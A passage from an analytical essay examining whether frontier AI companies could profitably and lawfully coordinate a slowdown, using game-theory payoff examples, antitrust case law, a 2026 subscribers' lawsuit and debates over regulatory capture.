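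If the two companies choose only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns 10 instead of 8 if the rival slows, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival races. Both therefore race and make 5, although both would prefer the 8 they would make if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither company is greedy or reckless and both sincerely wish the race were slower.

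However, companies compete repeatedly, which can change the result. Suppose each company slows down as long as the other does, but races forever once it sees the other cheat. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit earned one period from now. A patient company has a *d* near 1.

Slowing down forever is worth 8 + 8*d* + 8*d*² and so on, which adds up to 8/(1 − *d*). Cheating earns 10 once and 5 in every later period, which adds up to 10 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Slowing down is at least as good as cheating when

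8 ≥ 10(1 − *d*) + 5*d*, or *d* ≥ (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

The numerator is the extra profit from one period of cheating, and the denominator is the difference in profit between getting away with it and getting caught. An agreement can therefore survive on self-interest alone if both companies care enough about the future. But it may not arise, because if each company expects the other to race, both will, however patient they are.

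### What inspection is worth

That calculation assumed that each company notices cheating after one period. A training run in a rented data centre could stay secret for much longer. If cheating goes unseen for three periods, the cheater makes 10 in each of them before its profit falls to 5. The condition then becomes *d*³ ≥ 0.4, so *d* must be at least about 0.74.

Two companies whose *d* is 0.6 can keep to a slowdown and make 8 each per period if they can detect each other's cheating after one period. If detection takes three periods, the slowdown collapses and they make 5 each. Faster detection is therefore worth 3 per period to each company, and they could spend part of that on inspectors and still profit. This means embedded evaluators have commercial value as well as safety value. A company that wants a profitable slowdown has reason to invite inspection, because its rivals will not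 slow down unless they can check that it is keeping its promise.

Rivals also have to trust the evaluator. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Anthropic works with. If OpenAI or Google had the same doubts, METR's approval of Anthropic would do little to reassure them.

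A threshold of 0.74 is very low for ordinary business purposes, since a company that discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year has a *d* of about 0.98 per quarter. But *d* also falls if the company thinks the game may soon end. If it saw a 30 per cent chance each quarter that somebody would win the race for good, regardless of what the company did, its *d* would be about 0.68, which is enough when detection takes one quarter but too low when it takes three. People who expect superintelligence soon should therefore put more value on fast inspection than people who expect an ordinary market to continue for decades.

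Recursive self-improvement could make the threat in this example fail. The threat deters cheating only because a cheater's payoff falls back to 5 after it gets caught. If three secret periods of AI-driven research gave the cheater a permanent lead worth 8 per period, it would lose nothing by getting caught, and the threat wouldn't deter it, however patient it was. Inspectors would then have to catch the cheating before the lead became permanent.

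### Someone who keeps going

If there is also a third developer that has made no agreement, it improves its models while the two companies slow down and takes some of their customers. Slowing down together then earns them only 5 each, the same as they made by racing, and each could still make 10 by breaking the agreement. The condition becomes *d* ≥ (10 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 1, which no company that discounts the future at all can meet.

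A weaker outsider would reduce the profit from slowing together by less. If that profit fell to 6, the companies would still gain, but *d* would have to be at least 0.8.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." The example supports him if every serious competitor takes part and cheating is detected quickly. But the second step of his September plan covers only companies in democratic countries, so Chinese developers would not be included unless the much harder third step succeeded.

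He answers that the outsiders are far enough behind. Mowshowitz describes him as arguing that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He supports tighter export controls on chips, for example. Whatever their merits for national security, such controls would also keep the outsiders weak and so protect the profits of companies that had agreed to slow down. This is a reason to check his estimate of the lead independently, but not to assume it is wrong.

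"Commercial advantage" can also refer to either a company's advantage over its rivals or its profits. Amodei's sentence is most plausible in the first sense, because a company keeps its advantage over its rivals if they all slow down equally, even if they all sell less than they would have. It is less certain that a slowdown would also raise or preserve profits, which depends on what the companies save and how much their customers would have paid for better models.

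### Leaders and followers

The earlier example assumed two equal companies for simplicity. If one is ahead instead, the leader might make 7 and the follower 3 when both race. A slowdown that preserves their positions raises these amounts to 11 and 5. The total is 16, the same as for equal companies that slow down, but the leader gains 4 and the follower only 2.

The leader and the follower differ more in what they could gain by breaking the agreement than in what they gain from the slowdown. Suppose a leader that races alone makes 12, slightly more than the 11 it makes by slowing down, while a follower that races alone makes 10 instead of 5 because it can overtake the leader. The leader will then keep to the agreement if its *d* is at least (12 − 11)/(12 − 7) = 0.2, while the follower needs a *d* of at least (10 − 5)/(10 − 3), or about 0.71. A slowdown that keeps everyone in place suits the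 leader, but the follower has to accept second place for as long as it lasts.

But a follower can have its own reasons to agree. If the leader's AI is speeding up the leader's research, the follower may expect to fall further behind in a race and make 1 instead of 3, which lowers its threshold to about 0.56. The rules could also favor the follower. If limits bind only companies above some level of capability, a follower just below that level could catch up without breaking any promise, and the leader would stand to lose.

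Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was leading the AI race when he called for a slowdown. It was about to list its shares and was "beating OpenAI at its own game". On these numbers, a slowdown that preserves companies' relative positions would be most attractive at such a time.

By the end of October Anthropic's lead looked less secure. Mowshowitz writes that it had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, after a period of problems with the practical quality of its models. A company that is losing its lead has an even stronger reason to want everyone to stop where they are. A critic could therefore attribute the same essay to Anthropic's strength in September or to its later weakness. Because self-interest fits both cases, it is little help in working out why Amodei wrote the essay. Amodei acknowledges a tension in being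 ahead, as he thinks a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices but also makes the whole field go faster.

### Accidents, recruits and lost customers

A company that slows down might save on training costs and also avoid an accident. Amodei thinks the AI takeover of the internet he fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a few extra months of safety work cut the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $2 billion. That is only about an eighth of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, so a delay that cost the company much of its market would still be a bad bargain for its stockholders.

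Insurance would not remove this risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that cannot insure itself should be more careful, but it cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the loss. Self-interest therefore favours some caution, but less than the rest of the world would want.

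An accident at one AI company can also hurt a more careful competitor, by frightening its customers or leading to hasty new rules. This gives the careful company another reason to prefer a shared slowdown, since slowing down alone doesn't make its rivals' models safer.

A reputation for caution can also attract staff. Amodei says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected that this was the reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. If so, caution benefits the company, because skilled researchers are scarce. But Amodei is describing his own company's successes, and Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. Even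 if the effect is as strong as Amodei thinks, it favours a company that is more careful than its rivals, and a rule that made every company equally careful would remove that advantage.

Customers do not always reward restraint. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing. The dispute was about limits on use, not a slowdown, but it shows that a company can lose one of the largest buyers there is over a safety policy.

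The strongest commercial argument against slowing down alone is that customers respond quickly to quality. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz links the slower growth partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival model from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer. If a few disappointing releases can slow growth, a long unilateral pause could slow it much more.

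### How much of today's AI is still unused

Three days after his September essay, Amodei spoke to an audience of his customers at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business-software company Salesforce. Huxiu's *刚刚，OpenAI与Anthropic CEO罕见同台，黄仁勋当场唱反调* (2026) reports his argument that even if models stopped improving that day, businesses would have obtained at most 5 to 10 per cent of the value that the current generation could provide. 정 (2026), in *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*, reports the same figures and his conclusion that pacing would not halt development or the spread of AI.

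His example came from Anthropic's own sales department. Its commercial chief used to search through screens of sales data and now asks Claude which deals are the week's ten largest, which ten the company is most likely to lose, what the stalled deals have in common, and how to rescue them. Existing models can do this, but few organisations have learned to build it into their work.

If Amodei is right, the companies could sell ten to twenty times as much value without inventing anything new, and slowing frontier development would cost them much less than it seems. Anthropic's accounts offer some support for this. According to Rijo, its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent by the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Much of the growth came from existing customers finding more uses for AI. But Anthropic released better models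 throughout that year, so we can't tell from this figure how much those customers would have spent on the old ones.

The 5 to 10 per cent figure is also an executive's estimate, and neither account of the speech gives a measurement to support it. Some of the unused value may be out of reach because current models make too many mistakes for the work. Getting that value would then require better models.

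Another difficulty is that the model companies might keep little of the remaining 90 per cent of the value. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper ones would catch up, competition would push prices down, and that value might go to the businesses using the models instead. According to Huxiu, Altman warned in a discussion of cyberattacks at the same conference that openly available models were closer to the frontier than people had expected. If the same is true of their other abilities, a leading company could not rely on its current models for income for long.

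The argument is therefore much stronger for a shared slowdown than for a unilateral one, because any seller can compete for customers who have not yet adopted AI. Those customers will have no loyalty to the company that slowed down and will probably choose whichever model is better or cheaper.

### Sacks's reply: go ahead

Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman almost at once that if they wanted to slow down, they should, since their companies were the frontier. According to Constantin, Sacks argued that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two of them to agree not to create it. Sacks objected to what they wanted from the government, accusing them of pretending to need an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to drop their request for an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for harm from defective products.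 He thought that law and the market already disciplined them.

Sacks is right that Anthropic is free to slow down. No law obliges it to train its next model as fast as it can, its directors may weigh the public benefit against profit, and it has money in the bank. A company can also take many precautions immediately and without anyone else's agreement, such as testing a model for longer, admitting evaluators or cancelling a dangerous experiment.

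He is also partly right that the companies need no formal agreement. In the repeated game, each slows down because it sees the other doing so and expects to lose if it speeds up again. Two companies that published reliable evidence of their own restraint might reach the same result, though competition law might not allow this.

His argument is weak on the cost of going first. In the two-company example, if one company slows down while its rival races, its profit falls from 5 to 2 and the rival's rises from 5 to 10. The race continues with the less cautious company in front, so a company that is free to slow down may still have no reason to. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI were both willing to slow down, they would have to worry about Google and Musk's company, which also build advanced models, and about Chinese developers, who are some way behind.

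In principle, product liability could solve the problem. Suppose a company that raced faced expected damages of 4 per period and one that slowed down faced none. A lone racer would make 6 instead of 10, and two racers would make 1 each. Each company would then make more by slowing down whatever its rival did, earning 8 rather than 6 if the rival slowed and 2 rather than 1 if it raced. The companies would not need a waiver, inspectors or a regulator to approve their models.

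Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove the maker was careless.

Liability works this well only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause. That expectation is reasonable when a faulty program deletes a customer's files, but much less so when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, when victims cannot trace an attack to a particular model, or when no court would still be able to award damages. These cases worry Amodei most. Mowshowitz quotes his response that "what we need is regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules". Amodei's November proposals would leave liability in place, which addresses part of Sacks's complaint but not the suspicion that a company may want the rules for other reasons.

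### Altman's warning about waiting for rivals

Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei that weekend, but at Dreamforce he said he was somewhat disappointed by the tone of the discussion. According to Huxiu, he complained that some companies were now in effect saying they would slow down or act responsibly only if their competitors did. He found this very dangerous. If a competitor began behaving badly tomorrow, he said, the public could fairly ask whether such a company would feel entitled to behave badly too.

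The example shows why he has a point. The slowdown in it holds because each company threatens to race if the other cheats. If racing means dropping safety tests, one company's cheating leads the rest to drop their tests too, and carrying out the threat creates the danger it was meant to prevent.

Companies can make the threat less destructive by racing for only one period and then slowing down again. A cheater would then gain 2 at once and lose 3 one period later, so it would not gain overall as long as *d* was at least two-thirds. Companies could also keep certain precautions whatever their rivals do, such as testing a model before anyone uses it, and threaten only to speed up in other ways.

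Amodei's comparison at the conference fits this division. He argued that if a competitor's car had a serious brake failure, a responsible carmaker would immediately check its own brakes, spend more on safety, and then press for common standards across the industry. A carmaker can check its brakes without anyone else's cooperation. Altman's criticism therefore does not apply to the part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic had already adopted alone, but it does apply to the parts that limit speed.

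It applies more directly to Anthropic's earlier decision, in February 2026, to drop a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outran its safety research. Semafor reports that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Dropping the pledge was a sensible business decision for a company that expects to make 2 by slowing down alone. The decision is also very close to the attitude Altman described, because the old pledge set a minimum that would have held whatever rivals did.

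Anthropic's current policy has a safeguard for this kind of reasoning. When the company wants to go ahead largely because other companies' systems already make the risk unavoidable, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, according to Sharma. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate.

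Altman's principle also creates a difficulty for his own company. Taken literally, it would require OpenAI to go as slowly as safety requires and accept losing customers, even if Anthropic and Google did not slow down. Yet he has also asked for US regulation and an agreement with China, and neither would be necessary if every company could be trusted to slow down on its own.

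## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

In the two-company example, slowing down was profitable only when both rivals did it, partly because each could sell its existing models for longer and put off cutting prices. Antitrust law exists to protect customers from this kind of coordination, which would make them wait longer for better models and pay more for the old ones in the meantime.

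In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. His argument starts from one sentence of the Sherman Act of 1890.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it has to show that competitors made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

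Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company does not violate it by stopping training on a model for its own reasons. Nor, generally, do two companies that each slow down because they see the other doing so. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for the point that such silent coordination is lawful under Section 1. Two AI companies would be in a much weaker legal position if they exchanged promises to slow down.

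If there is an agreement, a court judges it in one of two ways. It condemns a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering why the companies made them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, and Felstead counts limits on developing a product as restrictions on output. For most other agreements, the court applies the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

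The choice between the two could decide a case about a pause. Under the per se rule, the court would find against the AI companies even if they had excellent evidence that their pause had prevented a disaster, because it would not consider that evidence.

### College football and engineers' fees

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan by the NCAA, which runs American college sport, to limit how many football games its members could sell to television. The Court wrote that output limits among competitors are ordinarily illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But it judged the NCAA's plan under the rule of reason instead, because colleges cannot play football unless they agree on such things as the size of the field. It still ruled against the NCAA.

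AI companies could try the same argument, that nobody can supply a safe frontier model unless all of them agree on some limits. They would struggle to make it, because each of them already sells frontier models without such an agreement. Felstead also mentions that courts sometimes don't apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they have little experience of. No court has much experience of AI pauses, so the companies might avoid the per se rule this way, but they would still face the rule of reason, under which they would need a benefit that the law recognises.

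*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that safety may not justify an agreement among competitors to limit competition. An engineering association had banned its members from competing on price for a job, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, bad engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition in its own field was dangerous.

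The case for pacing is uncomfortably close to this. Amodei writes that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. That may well be true of the industry, but a company that used it as a legal defence would be making the same argument as the engineers.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. This differs only in degree, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. A company would do better to argue that a shared safety standard improves competition, perhaps because customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one and would buy more if they could. That argument supports a common testing standard much better than it supports a halt to training.

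### The same pause under four arrangements

In 2023 two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing. Evaluators test each new model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and holds back similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. Researchers then investigate the danger, and the developers resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

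Alaga and Schuett describe four ways competitors could arrange a slowdown, and Felstead's 2025 paper assesses the legal risk of each. Suppose company A's model turns out to be able to help someone build a biological weapon, and company B is training a similar model.

| Version | Why company B stops | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It chooses to, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
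| Mutual auditor | It has a contract with an auditor that also audits A | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has a contract with A and the other developers | High, because a court could treat it as a per se illegal output restriction |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation obliges it to | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

The mutual auditor is the hardest version to judge. A and B have signed nothing with each other, and an independent auditor applying objective tests looks quite unlike a cartel. But B has promised to stop when A's model fails, so A's result reduces B's output just as it would under a direct agreement. Signing separate contracts with a middleman may not protect the companies either. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired with one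 another through their dealings with the same cinema operator. The operator had sent them all one letter naming every recipient, so each knew what the others were being asked to do.

OpenAI's charter contains an older, similar promise. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally but would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it, and the charter itself mentions "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI's lawyers might have to advise against keeping the promise, though its terms are so vague that the situation may never arise.

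### The better the pause, the stronger the evidence

Felstead's most important point is that the same features that make a pause hold also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement and what its terms were. A pause needs a firm commitment, a duty to notify the other companies, a way to verify that everyone has stopped, and consequences for anyone who cheats.

In the previous section's repeated game, the slowdown survived because each company could quickly detect cheating and would respond by racing. If the companies put that arrangement in writing, the document would be the main evidence against them in a lawsuit. They would be much safer in court leaving it unwritten and unverified, but then neither would have much reason to trust the other.

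Anthropic's June offer has the same difficulty. The terms Favaro and Clark thought a pause would need are sensible, but they would also make the pause a detailed agreement among rivals about when to bring products to market. Felstead concludes that even if the companies solved the verification problem, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against signing.

### Why a statute would largely solve the problem

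If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at certain thresholds, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, though the effect on customers could be the same. For example, Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for its own research. It would be legally risky for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree on that wait among themselves, but they could lawfully follow it if Congress imposed it.

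The companies may also ask for such a law together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying, even for rules that would restrict competition. A statute would also bind a company that would never sign an agreement, although it would do little about developers in China.

Existing statutes do not go far enough to cover a pause. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) identifies the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as the main candidate. It guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it might cover shared safety research but not a pause. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow pauses tied to specific dangers,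 with a time limit and outside review. He thinks legislation is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### A waiver for conversations

Amodei asked for something smaller in September. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to mediate safety talks between AI companies "or at least enable" them, and that he thought enabling them would require the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

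A waiver for conversations would help companies compare test results, describe incidents and discuss common standards. It may not cover the next step in Amodei's plan, an agreement to limit the rate of progress, which Felstead considers the most legally risky part. For that, Amodei would need either a wider waiver or a law. The legislation he outlined in November would impose the limits directly, which would remove most of the need for a waiver.

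It also matters who grants the waiver. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal enforcement, can promise not to sue. But state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases, and Felstead notes that federal restraint does not bind the states. Only Congress could give the companies dependable protection. Even that would not apply abroad, and Constantin observes that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

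Altman is right that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law to take precautions by itself. Two days after his reply, OpenAI said it was already working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to train more slowly would be a harder case, and Altman's confidence would not give them a legal defence.

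### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this reduces the value of a subscription.

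The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, the day of the essay and the other leaders' replies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they trace the beginnings of the coordination to the employees' statement of July. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

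On the public record, this looks like a weak case. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei, but agreeing with an opinion is different from agreeing to do something. None of the replies on 12 September set a rate of progress, a starting date or a penalty. The July statement asked for government support, the sort of request that *Noerr* protects. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models. Their case would be much stronger if the companies had made more specific promises in private.

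A court can award three times the actual loss. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million subscribers paying $20 a month received a service worth 10 per cent less for a year. They would lose $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. Anthropic alone takes in more than that in a week, so the damages would not ruin the companies. But violating Section 1 can also be a crime, with prison terms of up to ten years. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute executives over a public safety pact, though few lawyers would advise a client to rely on that.

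News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

### The response from regulators and antitrust experts

On 15 September, three days after the essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration has since dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a "broad" exemption from Congress and regulators, whereas Amodei's essay asked for a narrow one.

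Congress had been more receptive. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. That was before the September essay made the subject so contentious.

Guidance may be easier to get than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in 2026. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, had voted against the withdrawal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for specific guidance on AI safety during the inquiry. The idea therefore has support outside the AI companies.

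In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the panel includes former senior enforcers from seven administrations.

Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought existing law was enough and suggested a standard-setting organisation, but accepted that fear of legal risk might deter some worthwhile cooperation. At least one was open to an exemption, but only for explicit coordination.

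One respondent objected to the question's first option, which assumed that courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel. Courts might have to weigh lost competition against safety to do so, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. The respondent still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law. But if the Supreme Court has ruled out safety as a defence, agencies can use guidance to tell companies what they won't challenge, but they can't change the law a judge must apply when a subscriber sues.

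### Obstacle or excuse

A binding agreement to train more slowly carries a real legal risk. Felstead, who favours such agreements, and several of the Chamber's experts, who are wary of them, agree on this. The risk is much smaller for almost everything else the companies might do about safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that they have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests, and he points to several existing routes with different degrees of protection.

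There is some evidence that the companies' worry is genuine. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, two years before it was promoting a slowdown. Stronger evidence comes from an April 2026 Bloomberg report, cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to catch outsiders who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The companies were unsure how much the law allowed them to share, even though they had an obvious commercial reason to share as much as possible and so no need for an excuse not to. But this uncertainty did not stop them from starting.

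A company could send the Justice Department a draft agreement and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge the plan. According to an article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, the department issued several such letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate, and it can expedite its review. A letter would not prevent a private lawsuit, so a cautious company might decline to sign the agreement even after a favourable one. But if a company complained for years that the law was an obstacle and never submitted a draft, its complaint would be hard to believe. Asking for a general exemption is weaker evidence of sincerity, because the company does not have to reveal what it would agree to.

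The steps a company takes on its own are also informative, because antitrust law cannot explain a failure to test its own models for longer or to admit evaluators. Anthropic has admitted evaluators and adopted its 14-day wait, so it has not used the law as a reason to do nothing, though it might still be using it as a reason not to do more.

Granting a waiver would be the most direct test, but the result could be hard to interpret. If the companies had legal protection and still signed nothing, they might have been insincere, or they might have been unable to check each other's data centres or unwilling to slow down while Chinese developers carried on. In the last two cases, the legal obstacle could still have been real.

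The subscribers' lawsuit may produce better evidence than any of this. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the subscribers' lawyers can demand internal messages about the slowdown. Those could show whether the companies drafted a specific agreement that company lawyers then blocked, or never drafted one.

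## Whether the calls are a bid for favourable rules or publicity

Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down risk prosecution, but they may lawfully ask Congress to slow them all down. A law is therefore the safer route for a company that wants protection from competition, and many critics think AI companies want a law for that reason. Others think the companies' warnings about danger are really a way to advertise how powerful their AI is. The accusation about publicity can be true even if Congress never passes a rule, so it needs different evidence.

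### Why a company might ask for regulation

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Each firm stands to gain a lot from a favourable rule while each customer loses only a little, so only the firms organise. Stigler's list of what an industry may want from the state includes control over the entry of new rivals and restrictions on substitutes for its product.

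One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines. In *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, Erickson (2026) uses the same example against the AI companies, pointing out that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure burdens competitors enough that they raise their prices or sell less. The company then wins customers or charges more, even if no competitor goes bankrupt. A company that truthfully complains about the cost of a rule may therefore still be better off with it.

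Bruce Yandle, writing in the same year, explained why such rules attract odd alliances. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked these laws too, because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also enriched criminals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. Amodei can fit both roles, since he has warned about AI for years and also runs a company that sells it.

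### A $50 million rule and two companies

If a new rule cost every AI company the same $50 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5 per cent of it on complying, while one with $100 million would spend 50 per cent. The smaller company would probably close or sell itself to a larger one.

The large company has also spent $50 million, so it may not want the rule. If it keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $125 million of new sales to get its money back. Its small rival had only $100 million of sales to lose, so the large company would be $10 million worse off even if it took over all the rival's customers.

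The large company gains if the rule removes several such rivals. Taking over the customers of four would bring in $160 million of profit, for a net gain of $110 million. The company also gains if weaker competition lets it raise its prices by 1 per cent, which would bring in about $100 million. Whether a company gains from a costly rule depends on how many competitors the rule would remove and whether those competitors were keeping its prices down.

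Paying $50 million a year would take about 0.07 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. But OpenAI and Google, the rivals most able to take Anthropic's customers, could afford it just as easily.

### The accusation

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* charges in its headline that Amodei's doomsday fears "conveniently crush his competition". Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "regulatory capture" is too mild a term, because big business doesn't need to capture rules it created. The criticism has some basis, since Anthropic published its own legislative proposal on testing in June 2026 and Amodei wrote that the company intended to put substantial money behind it. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and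 OpenAI.

Critics made the same charge against OpenAI years earlier. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* later accused the company of trying to increase its profits through regulatory capture.

The capture argument has three premises: the proposed rules would burden the caller's rivals more than the caller, the caller foresees this, and the caller wants the rules for this reason. People often move straight from the first premise to the third. *Regulatory Capture*, a post from the newsletter Hardcore Software, goes further and treats any well-placed company that begs for regulation as attempting capture, because such companies know more about the technology than regulators do. On that view, no request from such a company could count as sincere, so an observer could learn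 nothing about the company's motives from the details of the request.

The accusers also have interests. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends equal scepticism towards companies that lobby for regulation and those that lobby against it. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel, is a technology investor. His argument may still be right, and judging it requires looking at the rules themselves.

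### Would the rules burden rivals more?

The answer differs from one part of Amodei's proposals to the next.

Amodei's testing rule applies only above a threshold of computing power, so a start-up that builds on somebody else's model or trains a small one would pay nothing. This differs from the rules in a forecast described in *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, where high compliance costs leave generative AI to a few large companies. Some of those costs come from political rules about what AI may write, which could apply to providers of any size.

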